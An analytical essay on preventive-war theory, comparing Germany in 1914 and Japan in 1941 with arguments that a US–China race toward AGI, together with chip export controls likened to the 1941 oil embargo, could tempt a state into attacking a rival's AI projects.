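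Van Evera counts the absence of a preventive war as a failed test and concludes that windows can lead a state to risk war without leading it to start one. Bethmann Hollweg seems to have behaved in much the same way in early July 1914. The main difference is that Germany took its risk in a crisis where Russia was likely to fight.

Van Evera chose the cases for all three tests partly because their windows were large or seemed so. The tests can show that leaders respond to windows, but not how often a window ends in war. He also estimates that about ten major wars would not have started without a real or imagined window, but he gives no count of the windows that closed without war.

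### Imagined windows

Van Evera argues more broadly that leaders see far more windows than exist. As evidence, he lists preventive wars that ruined or disappointed the states that started them, including those started by France in 1792 and 1870, the Confederacy in 1861, Germany in 1914 and Israel in 1956. He also lists a few successes, such as Japan's attack on Russia in 1904 and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967.

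This list mixes up two mistakes. A government can wrongly believe that its power is about to fall, and it can wrongly believe that attacking will help. Germany probably made both mistakes in 1914. Japan made only the second, because its decline was real. Van Evera accepts that Japan's window was large but says it was not large enough to make war worthwhile. A war that ended badly therefore does not prove that the window was imaginary.

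Van Evera's *Causes of War* does not resolve why leaders imagine windows. His *Militarism*, published two years later, offers a partial answer. Armed forces want money, prestige and freedom from civilian control, so they tend to exaggerate threats and the usefulness of force, including the benefits of striking before a window closes. They do this to persuade civilians to fund an army, not to use it, but both civilians and officers may come to believe the exaggerations. Van Evera considers Germany before 1914 and Japan before 1941 the only two full-blown cases of this.

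### Statistical evidence

A large sample of pairs of states can include the peaceful cases that histories of wars leave out. But preventive war depends on what leaders expect, and most data sets record only the power states already have. In *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, Bell and Johnson (2015) built a statistical model to forecast each state's power and used it to estimate its future chance of winning a war. They found that when one state's expected future chance of winning goes up, the other state in the pair becomes more likely to start a war against it.

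This supports Fearon's argument, but it doesn't mean that war becomes likely. The Correlates of War project, which many such studies use, counts only 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980. If two rivals have a one in 1,000 chance of war in a given year, a shift in power that doubles the risk would still leave them a 998 in 1,000 chance of peace that year.

The forecasts also come from a model, not from the leaders. The German General Staff of 1914 expected a much stronger Russia than later events justified, and a model that forecast Russian power more accurately would miss the fear that mattered. Levy adds that the usual indicators, such as population, industry and army size, do not capture sudden steps like a finished railway or a first nuclear weapon. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) describes large and rapid shifts in economic power, by contrast, as exceedingly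 rare.

### Rising powers whose growth stalls

The political scientist Michael Beckley, sometimes writing with the historian Hal Brands, argues instead that the greatest danger comes from a power whose long rise has slowed. Its people and leaders have come to expect more wealth and status, and fear they will never get it. They may repress critics at home and use force abroad to secure markets, raw materials or territory while they still can. Beckley and Brands use Germany before 1914 and Japan before 1941 as leading examples, and have applied the argument to China since 2021.

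Many critics dispute what the argument implies about China. Oriana Skylar Mastro and Derek Scissors replied in 2022 that Chinese power had not peaked, and in 2024 Evan Medeiros argued that China's leaders do not believe it has. M. Taylor Fravel, who studies China's territorial disputes, argued in 2023 that China's past behaviour gives little support to the related idea that it starts conflicts abroad to distract from trouble at home.

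Germany is also an awkward example because its economy was still growing strongly in 1914, and Moltke was frightened by Russia's army, not by the state of German industry. Brands and Beckley can reply that Germany felt hemmed in by hostile alliances, but that makes encirclement the cause more than a stalled economy.

Japan fits the thesis better. Its growth slowed in the 1920s, the Depression closed many of its markets, and it seized Manchuria in 1931. But the seizure came ten years before Pearl Harbor, and an American embargo set the deadline in 1941. The thesis therefore explains Japan's drive for an empire better than its decision to attack the United States. It also has to explain why some slowdowns did not lead to war. Japan's growth stalled again in the 1990s, but it attacked no one, probably because it had American protection and could still trade freely.

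### What separated war from restraint

| Condition | Germany, 1914 | Japan, 1941 | Governments that held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of the shift | About three years | Two years at most for oil, about three for warships | No clear date in 1905, but a sudden step with China's bomb |
| Belief that war was inevitable | Moltke was certain, Bethmann Hollweg less so | The high command assumed it, but Kaya and Togo did not | Strong in Britain in the 1930s, weaker in Washington in 1953 |
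| A plan with some chance of victory | Defeat France in about forty days, then turn east | Seize the south and outlast American patience | No plan for a cheap victory over the Soviet Union |
| Acceptable alternatives | Leaders dismissed higher taxes and a defensive strategy | The army refused to leave China | Rearmament for Britain, deterrence for the United States |
| Military influence | Generals shaped the choices, but the chancellor and Kaiser decided | The army could bring down a cabinet | Civilians turned down officers who wanted war, in Berlin in 1905 and in Washington |

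Speed made a large difference in Japan, where the oil shortage turned a three-year problem into one the government had to settle within months. German leaders had more time. They could have waited until 1915 and fought on terms not much worse, which is one reason to think the murder in Sarajevo mattered as much as the date of Russia's programme. The United States did not attack China over its bomb, which shows that even an abrupt change need not lead to an attack.

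A belief that war is inevitable is dangerous only when leaders also believe that their odds of winning are falling. British leaders in the 1930s believed war was inevitable but did not believe their odds were falling, so they waited. In Germany, Moltke believed both. Van Evera writes that Japan's leaders also expected the Americans to attack later. Tojo voiced that fear, but Nagano admitted that he did not know whether they would. Japanese leaders were more certain that Japan would become helpless than that anyone would invade it.

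Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941 each had a plan that offered some hope, but they could not reasonably rely on it because it depended on how other countries would behave. Van Evera (1984), in *The Cult of the Offensive*, reports that Jagow forecast in February 1914 that the German fleet would keep Britain out of a European war. Japan counted on Germany to defeat Britain and on the Americans to lose interest. American planners in the late 1940s had no such hope, because they expected to lose western Europe in the first months of a war.

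The states that held back seem to differ most from those that went to war in how their leaders saw the alternatives. Every government that held back could describe a future without war that it was willing to accept, such as parity with the Soviet Union or a rearmed Britain, while German and Japanese leaders described theirs as destruction or surrender. Whether a future is acceptable is partly a matter of judgement, however. Germany could have afforded a larger army and Japan could have left China, and these sacrifices now look small next to the wars they chose.

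Military influence helps explain why those futures looked so bad. The German General Staff had no plan for standing on the defensive, and the Japanese army treated withdrawal from China as the first step to losing Korea. But pressure from officers was neither sufficient nor necessary for war. German officers had failed to get a war three times before 1914, and in 1939 Hitler wanted war while many of his generals thought Germany was not ready.

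## The same reasoning applied to artificial general intelligence, 2014 to 2026

The governments that let windows close in 1936, 1953 and 1964 could all imagine a later peace they would accept. Several writers on AI argue that a state watching its rival approach AGI might be unable to imagine one, and might therefore attack first. Their usual example is the United States and China, with the United States in the lead.

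Many of them are more worried about *superintelligence*, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, than about AGI itself. They think AGI could lead to superintelligence through an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI that can do AI research builds better AI, which then does the research faster. If that happened, a small lead in AGI could quickly become a very large one.

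### From Bostrom to the threat of sabotage

A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead great enough for one state to impose its will on all others and keep that position. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, by pimpale, traces the term to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom thought a powerful state might try to take over a foreign AI project by espionage, threats or conquest. If it could not, it might destroy the project, especially if the host country had no effective deterrent. He discussed this briefly in a book mainly about how people could control a superintelligence.

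Ten years later Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, built a political argument around the decisive lead. In his essay *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), he wrote that superintelligence would give a decisive economic and military advantage and that China was still in the race. He wanted the United States to get far enough ahead that it could give up part of its lead to work on safety and then negotiate rules from a position of strength.

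*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepted two assumptions behind the case for racing: that superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and understand this. It then argued that such a government would not wait quietly while a rival built superintelligence. A state could race safely if its rivals did not know what superintelligence could do, but the case for racing assumes that they do. It could try to keep its project secret, but the project would probably be too large to hide. Its rivals might also hold back because they thought they could still win, but then the race would be close and nobody could count on winning.

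Katzke and Futerman thought that a rival might try a limited attack on data centres and chip factories, using hacking, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons. The rival might judge that the United States would not respond with full nuclear retaliation, and prefer that risk to permanent insecurity. They called this "preemptive", but in Levy's terms it would be preventive. They concluded that states would prefer mutual restraint if they could check that others were complying.

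Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed a strategy for keeping the peace through the threat of attack. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They named the strategy Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither superpower would start a nuclear war because both would be destroyed. Under MAIM, if a state bids for world dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project by hacking it or, if necessary, striking its data centres. The prospect of sabotage is meant to deter states from making the bid. Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers are already in this position.

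*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a reply published in RAND's newsletter on the geopolitics of AGI, objects to keeping order through threats of preventive war and recommends mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience instead. RAND, an American research organisation that has advised the armed forces since the 1940s, has published much of the work on this question.

### The argument as four premises

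These writers differ about what governments should do, but the case for expecting an attack has the same structure in all of them:

1. AGI will give the first state to develop it a decisive and lasting advantage.
2. The state that is behind comes to believe this while it can still act.
3. It expects the leader to use the advantage against it.
4. It believes that an attack would stop or delay the leader at a cost it can bear.

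The first premise requires a sudden jump in power. Katzke and Futerman point out that if AI improved armed forces only gradually, other states could develop their own AI and stay roughly level. They also think the advantage would be decisive only if it undermined a nuclear power's ability to retaliate, and many strategists doubt that it would.

In Powell's version of the bargaining model, much depends on how decisive the advantage is. Suppose that two states are competing for a stake worth 100, that each has an even chance of winning a war now, and that war destroys a fifth of the stake. Attacking is worth 40 to the state that is behind, half of the 80 that survives. If it waits, its rival will be certain to win any later war. If that war would also destroy a fifth of the stake, the rival could gain only 80 by fighting, so it would accept a settlement that left the weaker state 20. Attacking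 is therefore better than waiting. If war would destroy half the stake, however, attacking is worth only 25, while waiting can be worth 50, and peace can hold. Attacking is the better choice only when war would destroy less than a third of the stake.

A decisive strategic advantage could remove this protection. If the leader could disarm its rival without destroying anything, it would not need to leave the rival a share. Waiting would then be worth nothing to the rival, and attacking would be better even if the war destroyed 90 of the 100. This is why the AGI argument can seem to justify almost any risk. But it does so only if the leader would take everything, and the calculation leaves out the people the war would kill.

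The second premise is about what a government believes, so a government could attack a project that would have failed anyway. Germany went to war partly because of a forecast, probably too high, of how strong Russia would be by 1917. A government could also ignore a project that was about to succeed.

Some advocates of an American lead have given rivals reasons to accept the third premise. Katzke and Futerman quote Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who wrote in 2024 that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and hoped for an "eternal 1991". The collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991 left the United States without an equal. Chinese leaders are unlikely to want that position made permanent, even if nobody in Washington intends to attack them.

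The attack in the fourth premise is much smaller than those of 1914 and 1941, because a state that bombed data centres would only be trying to delay its rival. The closest earlier example is Israel's attack on the Iraqi reactor in 1981. Levy's warning about targets that can rebuild within a few years applies here, although a short delay might be enough for a state that was close behind and expected the delay to let it finish first.

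### How likely RAND's researchers think an attack is

Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND have written the most systematic study of the question, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* (2025). In an earlier version, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, they ask whether AGI could tempt states into war if the forecasts of its effects are right. Clark (2025), one of Anthropic's founders, quotes their main conclusions in his newsletter, *Import AI 430*.

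They identify four variables that affect the pressure to attack.

| Variable | The danger is greater if | The danger is smaller if |
|---|---|---|
| The expected shift in power | Leaders expect a large, fast and lasting shift | AGI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, so rivals have time to catch up |
| How well an attack would work | Development depends on a few vulnerable data centres | The data centres are dispersed, fortified and able to replace each other |
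| What an attack would cost | Leaders think they can keep the fighting limited | They expect a general war that could ruin them anyway |
| Whether conflict seems inevitable | Leaders expect a stronger rival to attack them or make extreme demands | They think they could live with a stronger rival |

In their view, an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting gain for whoever is first. Self-improving AI could produce such a change. If AI is more like earlier technologies, a government that is behind has less reason to expect to stay behind.

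Burdette and Demelash examined three scenarios and concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They think a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. A plausible reason is that a state with AGI knows what the technology can do, while a state without it has to rely on forecasts.

This finding reverses the usual picture, in which the state that is behind attacks out of desperation. It also makes the Cold War a closer parallel than 1914 or 1941. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union or China to protect its nuclear lead, which gives some support to the low estimate.

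In the worst case they describe, leaders would have to think that AGI will shift power irrevocably, that this will leave them at the mercy of enemies committed to destroying them, that force can prevent it, and that they can avoid a general war that would destroy them anyway. Then, they write, leaders "might roll the iron dice". Bethmann Hollweg used the same image on 1 August 1914, the day Germany declared war on Russia.

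The condition about avoiding a general war may be too strict. Moltke wanted a war that he expected to be ruinous, and several Japanese leaders accepted one that they expected to lose. Leaders who think they are doomed without a war may not insist on a limited one. Nuclear weapons give leaders a much stronger reason to avoid a general war, but the record before 1945 suggests that they might still risk one in a crisis.

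Another RAND paper, *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* ("Geopolitical Risks in a Race to Artificial General Intelligence"), finds that uncertainty about what AGI will do could lead leaders to fear the worst and feel strong pressure to act, or to refuse to take great risks over a danger whose size and date are unclear. Germany's restraint in 1905, before its generals feared a particular date, fits the second possibility.

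Clark concludes from Burdette and Demelash's work that political leaders who are convinced AGI will transform the world are more likely to consider an attack. He treats this as a real dilemma for people who expect that change and want to tell leaders so, because few people would want to keep governments uninformed. Burdette and Demelash's own advice partly avoids the dilemma, because spreading out and fortifying data centres would make an attack less useful whatever leaders believed.

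### Reasons to doubt a war, and reasons to fear one

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, October 2026) gave several reasons to doubt that AI would cause a preventive war. Superintelligence is still theoretical, so policymakers are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. An attacker might be unable to eliminate a rival's programme, and it is unclear whether hacking would be enough. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war over an activity that looks harmless.

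But they still think a government might risk nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, as the United States risked one in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. They consider this especially likely if it became evident that the rival's leading AI systems were undergoing an intelligence explosion. Nobody would then dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and the rival's AI work would no longer look harmless. Two of their reasons for doubt could disappear just when the danger was greatest. The fear of nuclear retaliation and the difficulty of a successful attack would remain.

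They also worry about Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and which China claims as its own. An AI race could make a crisis over the island more likely to end in war. Such a crisis would resemble July 1914 more closely than a surprise attack on data centres would. In 1914, fear of Russia's growth made Bethmann Hollweg take a risk over Serbia. A government that feared losing the AI race might likewise take a risk over Taiwan that it would otherwise refuse.

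Rendall and colleagues criticise Aschenbrenner for seeming to assume that the United States could reach superintelligence without China first launching a preventive war. They also argue that a race could lead people to lose control of AI. They quote a warning by Hendrycks and colleagues that officials might accept a risk of ten per cent or more of losing control if the alternative was to fall behind. A state that expected to lose the race could therefore take risks with safety instead of going to war. Complacency about superintelligence makes an attack less likely, but it does not reduce this danger, since governments that dismiss superintelligence are also unlikely to prepare for it.

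### Exercises, models and a plan to ride out the transition

RAND has tested how people might reason about AGI by asking them to advise the American government in imagined crises. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes one set of these exercises. Participants' advice depended on how much time they thought the government had, which in turn depended on what they thought AGI was. Those who thought AGI gave a first-mover advantage recommended a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures.

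Participants in an exercise do not have to live with the results, so this is weak evidence of what a president would do. Still, it is consistent with Van Evera's prediction that belief in a closing window makes governments hurry.

Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) studies the race with game theory. In the basic model, the two sides end up sabotaging each other because neither can do better by changing its behaviour alone, and the possibility of a preemptive strike makes the situation less stable. Cooperation becomes possible when Root adds dangers that both sides share, such as misuse of AI or AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend. The basic result is less reassuring than MAIM, whose supporters hope the threat of sabotage will be enough.

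In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) regard the belief in an overwhelming first-mover advantage as itself a security risk. They advise making the AI industry more resilient and developing defences against an opponent's AI-enabled weapons, so that the United States can survive the arrival of AGI whatever course it takes. They do not propose to win the race or slow it down. Their strategy would weaken the first of the four premises by making a rival's lead less decisive, and the fourth by making an attack less effective.

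### A proposal to prepare for strikes on Chinese data centres

Most of these writers imagine China attacking an American project. Jacob Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama administration, considered the opposite case in *Superpowers and AGI*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published on 27 August 2026. The report examines how AGI could affect competition between the two countries, without judging whether or when AGI will arrive. One measure it discusses is a military strike on Chinese data centres. At an online event the following week, Stokes said that agencies such as the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should begin working out what intelligence they would need to justify such action.

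This is contingency planning, and Stokes does not speak for the government. But it would move the idea from theory towards the kind of staff work that shaped the choices of 1914, when the German General Staff had only one plan ready. If American agencies prepared a strike in advance, a president in a crisis would have that option ready and might have little time to look for others.

Within days, the Chinese news site Guancha (2026) reported that an American think tank had proposed attacking Chinese data centres, and its headline called the idea extremely reckless. The article objected to treating a technology that did not yet exist as grounds for attacking civilian infrastructure. Chinese readers could wrongly assume that Stokes spoke for the American government, much as foreign readers before 1914 assumed that General Bernhardi spoke for the German government. Those readers would then have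 another reason to believe that the United States meant them harm.

### The history behind the argument

Few of these arguments rest on the decisions of 1914 or 1941. Rendall and colleagues mention neither year. They write that states have resorted to preventive war when they feared a rival's decisive advantage, citing Copeland's *The Origins of Major War* and Bostrom. Germany's decision in 1914 is one of Copeland's main cases, but they draw on it only through the general theory. Their own historical example is the Cuban missile crisis.

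Katzke and Futerman reason from nuclear deterrence and quote a 1990 Soviet-American statement on strategic stability. Hendrycks and colleagues modelled MAIM on mutual assured destruction. Burdette and Demelash use concepts political scientists developed to explain preventive war. Their most recognisable echo of 1914 is the phrase "iron dice".

James Fearon, whose model of the commitment problem underlies much of this reasoning about preventive war, contributed to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). According to Rendall and colleagues, he doubts that even superintelligence could overcome the countermeasures that protect nuclear forces. He therefore questions whether AGI would shift power enough to set off a preventive war.

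The preference for Cold War examples is reasonable because the United States and China both have nuclear weapons. But the Cold War ended without a war between the superpowers, so it provides little evidence about how leaders behave when they decide to attack. The records of 1914 and 1941 contain much more of this evidence, including what Bethmann Hollweg told Riezler and what Kaya asked Nagano.

### What American and Chinese officials appear to believe

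The argument requires governments to believe that AGI would be decisive, and there is little evidence that they do. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Katzke and Futerman judged a month later that such ideas had not yet influenced policy much, and that most American politicians wanted to keep a general technological lead over China. In March 2025 The Washington Times (2025) reported that Jim Mitre of RAND had told a Senate committee that AGI might bring a first-mover advantage through the sudden appearance of a "decisive wonder weapon". His testimony does not show that the senators accepted this possibility.

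President Donald Trump has since declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" This could refer to a decisive strategic advantage, but could equally refer to markets and prestige. His administration has also loosened its controls on selling advanced chips to China several times, which would be strange if it believed that the first state to reach AGI would dominate the other. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper based partly on interviews with senior national security leaders, expects AI to affect many functions of the state, from deterrence to economic resources and the ability to understand events, which is a broader view than expecting one decisive weapon.

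American talk of a race with China also serves domestic purposes. In Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, describes what she calls an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Some people who speak of a race believe in it, while others want contracts or lighter regulation. Van Evera found armed forces exaggerating threats in a similar way.

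Evidence suggests that China is less interested in AGI as a single prize. Rendall and colleagues find that China does not appear, at least in public, to be trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) attributes Chinese developers' different direction to limits on their industry and the government's priorities.

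Public statements are limited evidence, because a government that was racing would have good reason to hide it. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, gives a more specific reason for Chinese restraint. Influential people in China seem more likely than those in the United States to doubt that language models, the technology behind current chatbots, will lead to superintelligence.

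If Chinese leaders share that doubt, they do not hold the belief that would make them attack. But IAPS also expects China to follow American projects closely, through espionage as well as open sources, so its leaders could change their minds after seeing the results. German leaders worried about Russia's recovery for years before 1914, but a Chinese government that became convinced only after an intelligence explosion had begun might have to decide within months or weeks, less time than Japan had after the American oil embargo.

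## Chip export controls compared with the oil embargo of 1941

Since October 2022, the United States has limited sales to China of the most advanced AI chips, which a Chinese AGI project would need. Several writers have likened this to cutting off Japan's oil.

The political scientist Graham Allison made the comparison in 2020, before those controls existed. He asked whether an American ban on chip sales to Huawei, a Chinese telecommunications company, could have the same effect as the 1941 embargo (*Could Donald Trump's War Against Huawei Trigger a Real War With China?*, The National Interest). He imagined China blockading Taiwan, shutting down its power grid, or seizing the factories of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that made Huawei's best chips. He thought this was possible but unlikely, because he doubted the United States would fully enforce the ban.

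In *When Trade Leads to War*, Copeland (2022) applied his theory of trade expectations to the same problem. He argued that China's hopes of catching up with the United States depended on Taiwanese chips, much as Japan's position had depended on oil. If Chinese leaders suspected that Washington would cut off their supply of chips, they might take Taiwan before their economy declined. He advised the United States to assure China that it could keep buying Taiwanese chips, even if it could not buy the machines that make them.

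The investor Ray Dalio made the comparison directly in an interview reported by Fortune (2023): "Chips is like oil back then". But people can accept the comparison and still support the controls. *Biden's justified semiconductor restrictions bring a war with China closer*, in the Washington Examiner, called them necessary despite the danger of war.

### The controls in late 2026

The controls cover chips above certain performance thresholds and the equipment used to make them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) singles out the Dutch company ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest circuits.

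The United States has loosened its controls as well as tightened them. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, but in May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. After meeting the Chinese leader Xi Jinping that year, Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a powerful chip designed by the American company Nvidia. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), officials began judging applications case by case in January 2026. The chips had to pass through the United States, which charged a 25 per cent tariff. Ten Chinese companies won approval, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

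Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these licensed chips in the quarter ending on 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive said the company had stopped shipping them but did not explain why.

The day before, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had filed a new rule on rented computing. Chinese companies could previously use chips in a foreign data centre that they could not legally import. BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new rule took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out its terms, which leave China with these routes to computing power:

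| Route | Earlier in 2026 | From 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Import advanced chips | Licence needed; ten companies approved for the H200 | Licence needed; Nvidia no longer ships the H200 |
| Import chips below the thresholds | Open | Open |
| Rent computing abroad | Open | Chips for a data centre need a licence if it will supply Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of processing performance |
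| Obtain chips smuggled through Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Illegal | Illegal, and exports of advanced chips to those five countries now need a licence, with an exception for American companies |
| Make chips at home | Possible, but without the most advanced foreign machines | The same |

The rental threshold is about 750 H200s. Data centres that already supply more than this to Chinese companies have ninety days to get a licence. The rule also formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

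### Oil runs out, but chips keep working

Japan's planners could calculate when their oil would run out because the country consumed it as fuel. Chips are not used up in this way and usually last for several years, so a Chinese data centre full of H200s can do as much work next year as it does now. The controls therefore give China no date by which it must act.

Export controls can reduce China's share of the world's computing power even though the chips it already has keep working. Suppose that China has 30 units of computing power to America's 100, that it cannot add any, and that the American total doubles every year. China's total falls from 30 per cent of America's to 15 per cent after one year and 7.5 per cent after two. This decline is more like the one the Japanese navy forecast from American shipbuilding than like the oil shortage, which forced a decision within months.

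In Fearon's model, a gradual loss like this gives a state less reason to attack than a sudden one. A government would see the loss as much more urgent if it believed the first state to reach AGI would gain a decisive advantage. But its deadline would then be the date of the rival's breakthrough, which it could not calculate from its own stock of chips.

### China's other sources

Japan controlled sources for less than a quarter of the oil it used. China has a chip industry, but according to Copeland it still relied on Taiwan for more than 90 per cent of its high-tech chips in 2022. China could make some chips with features smaller than ten nanometres, but only Taiwan could mass-produce those with the smallest features to a high standard.

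China can also work around the controls. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024) describes a cycle in which the United States restricts more chips and Chinese companies turn to those just below the new threshold. It expects their biggest difficulty to be writing software that makes these chips perform well. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds that the controls include no way to check who uses a chip after it is sold, or to detect smuggling through other countries. Requiring a licence for large rentals does not solve that problem, because someone still has to identify the customer.

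This cycle resembles American policy in 1940. In *What the Lead Up to Pearl Harbor Says About US-China Relations Today*, a ChinaTalk interview with Barnhart, Jordan Schneider compared the old arguments over grades of gasoline with recent ones over which grade of chip Huawei may have. Chinese rentals of chips abroad have strengthened the case for wider controls, as Japan's purchases of gasoline just below the restricted grade did.

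However, China's government has turned away chips that it was free to import. According to a Reuters report on AsiaOne, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong in November because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Several big Chinese internet companies had obtained only about 10,000 each. Beijing wanted to reduce its dependence on American technology, even though its companies were short of computing power.

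Japan stocked up on oil in 1940, whereas Chinese leaders refused to let in the 600,000 chips. They would probably have accepted them if they thought they were about to become helpless for lack of American chips. Their refusal does suggest that they do not trust Washington to keep selling. Japan had the same reason for distrust in 1941, but it had no domestic oil industry that could grow enough to replace imports.

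### Taiwan's chip factories as a prize of war

Japan captured the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies but could not ship enough of the oil home. If China seized Taiwan, it might have no chips to ship, even though the voyage would be short.

Taiwan had 92 per cent of the world's leading-edge chip manufacturing in 2019, according to *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023). The paper suggests that Taiwan's government might sabotage the factories during an invasion, or that China might do so if other forces tried to free the island. Copeland warns that the fighting could destroy the factories by accident. Even an undamaged factory would need replacement parts for its Dutch machines, specialised materials from abroad, and engineers willing to stay. The Netherlands and Japan already restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, and an invasion would give them a strong reason to stop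 the remaining sales.

After consulting people in the industry, Allison estimated that seizing TSMC could give China another one to two years to develop its own chips. But he was thinking of Huawei's telecommunications business and wrote before the wider controls of October 2022. The estimate also seems to assume that the factories would keep running. If an invasion stopped them, China would lose its largest source of advanced chips.

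Copeland reports that in June 2022 a prominent Chinese economist said China should invade Taiwan and take its chip plants if Washington imposed sanctions like those on Russia. The proposal was for an extreme case and was not government policy.

China might instead attack TSMC's factories to hold back American AI, because they also make Nvidia's H200s. Destroying them would hold back Chinese AI too. Japan, by contrast, could not have reduced America's oil supply by taking the Indies. China's own need for Taiwanese chips has been a reason for restraint. When it punished Taiwan for a visit by the American politician Nancy Pelosi in August 2022, it restricted trade in farm products but not semiconductors. The more completely the United States cuts China off from Taiwan's best chips, the less China has to lose if the factories stop. The controls could therefore make Taiwan less safe even if its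 factories would be useless to an invader.

### How China interprets the controls

In both cases one country controls something that its rival badly needs, and the rival's government sees the restrictions as an attempt to keep it down. On 17 November 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry called the new US rule on chip exports "typical economic coercion" and accused the United States of suppressing China's high-tech industries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). In 1941 Japan's foreign minister complained of an "ever-strengthening chain of encirclement", in a cable quoted in BloombergQuint's *Japan's Path to World War II Shows Risks of Trump's Huawei Ban*. According to a commentary in the Indian outlet ThePrint, the chip sanctions "condemn China to be a second-rate power". Tojo feared a similar fate for Japan.

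American officials have usually described a narrower aim. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) quotes Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, on a "high fence around a small yard", meaning strict limits on a few technologies with military uses. BIS (2026) presents the latest rule as a way to stop people evading existing limits. But Bradford, Li and Waxman (2025) write that American officials also meant the 2022 controls to affect the chips behind China's broader economy. Since the same chips can train military and commercial systems, Chinese leaders have some reason to see the controls as a limit on their country's growth.

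Chinese leaders' public language is still much milder than what Japanese ministers said in private. Suzuki told the Imperial Conference that Japan would have to submit if it did not fight. China's commerce ministry threatened unspecified countermeasures but also asked Washington to return to consultation, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Chinese leaders may speak differently among themselves, and the notes of Japan's conferences became public only after the war.

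### China's response since 2022

Acheson was confident that Japan would not dare to fight, and Barnhart says in the ChinaTalk interview that this was the consensus in the State Department from 1931 to 1941. For dealing with China, Barnhart advises learning how its government makes decisions, because the Americans of 1941 did not understand how Japan's did. People who now argue that China would never fight over chips because it has too much to lose are reasoning as the State Department did about Japan.

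Other evidence for China's restraint is better than that argument, however. Japan attacked little more than four months after the freeze, while China has gone four years under the chip controls without attacking. *China's New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, uses government publications from 2018 to 2022 to trace a change in Chinese thinking about semiconductors. It treats the October 2022 controls mainly as a challenge for China's industrial policy. Chinese experts quoted in Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026) likewise predict a faster shift to domestic chips.

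China can also retaliate without going to war. It banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, minerals that American industry needs, and then suspended the ban. China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) reported that the suspension was due to end in late November. Japan had much less to withhold in 1941, although the American army worried about losing the Japanese silk it used for parachutes.

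Two days after BIS filed the new rule, Xi greeted Trump with a hug at the airport in Shenzhen for their third summit of the year. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero told China Money Network that Beijing blames the latest controls partly on divisions within the American administration, which gives it a reason to stay close to Trump. The two leaders promised more cooperation on AI, but the chip dispute remained unresolved, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Friendly talks are weak evidence of peaceful intentions, since Japan also negotiated while it prepared to attack. But Xi can seek changes in American policy at these summits, which Konoe could not do because he never got his meeting with Roosevelt.

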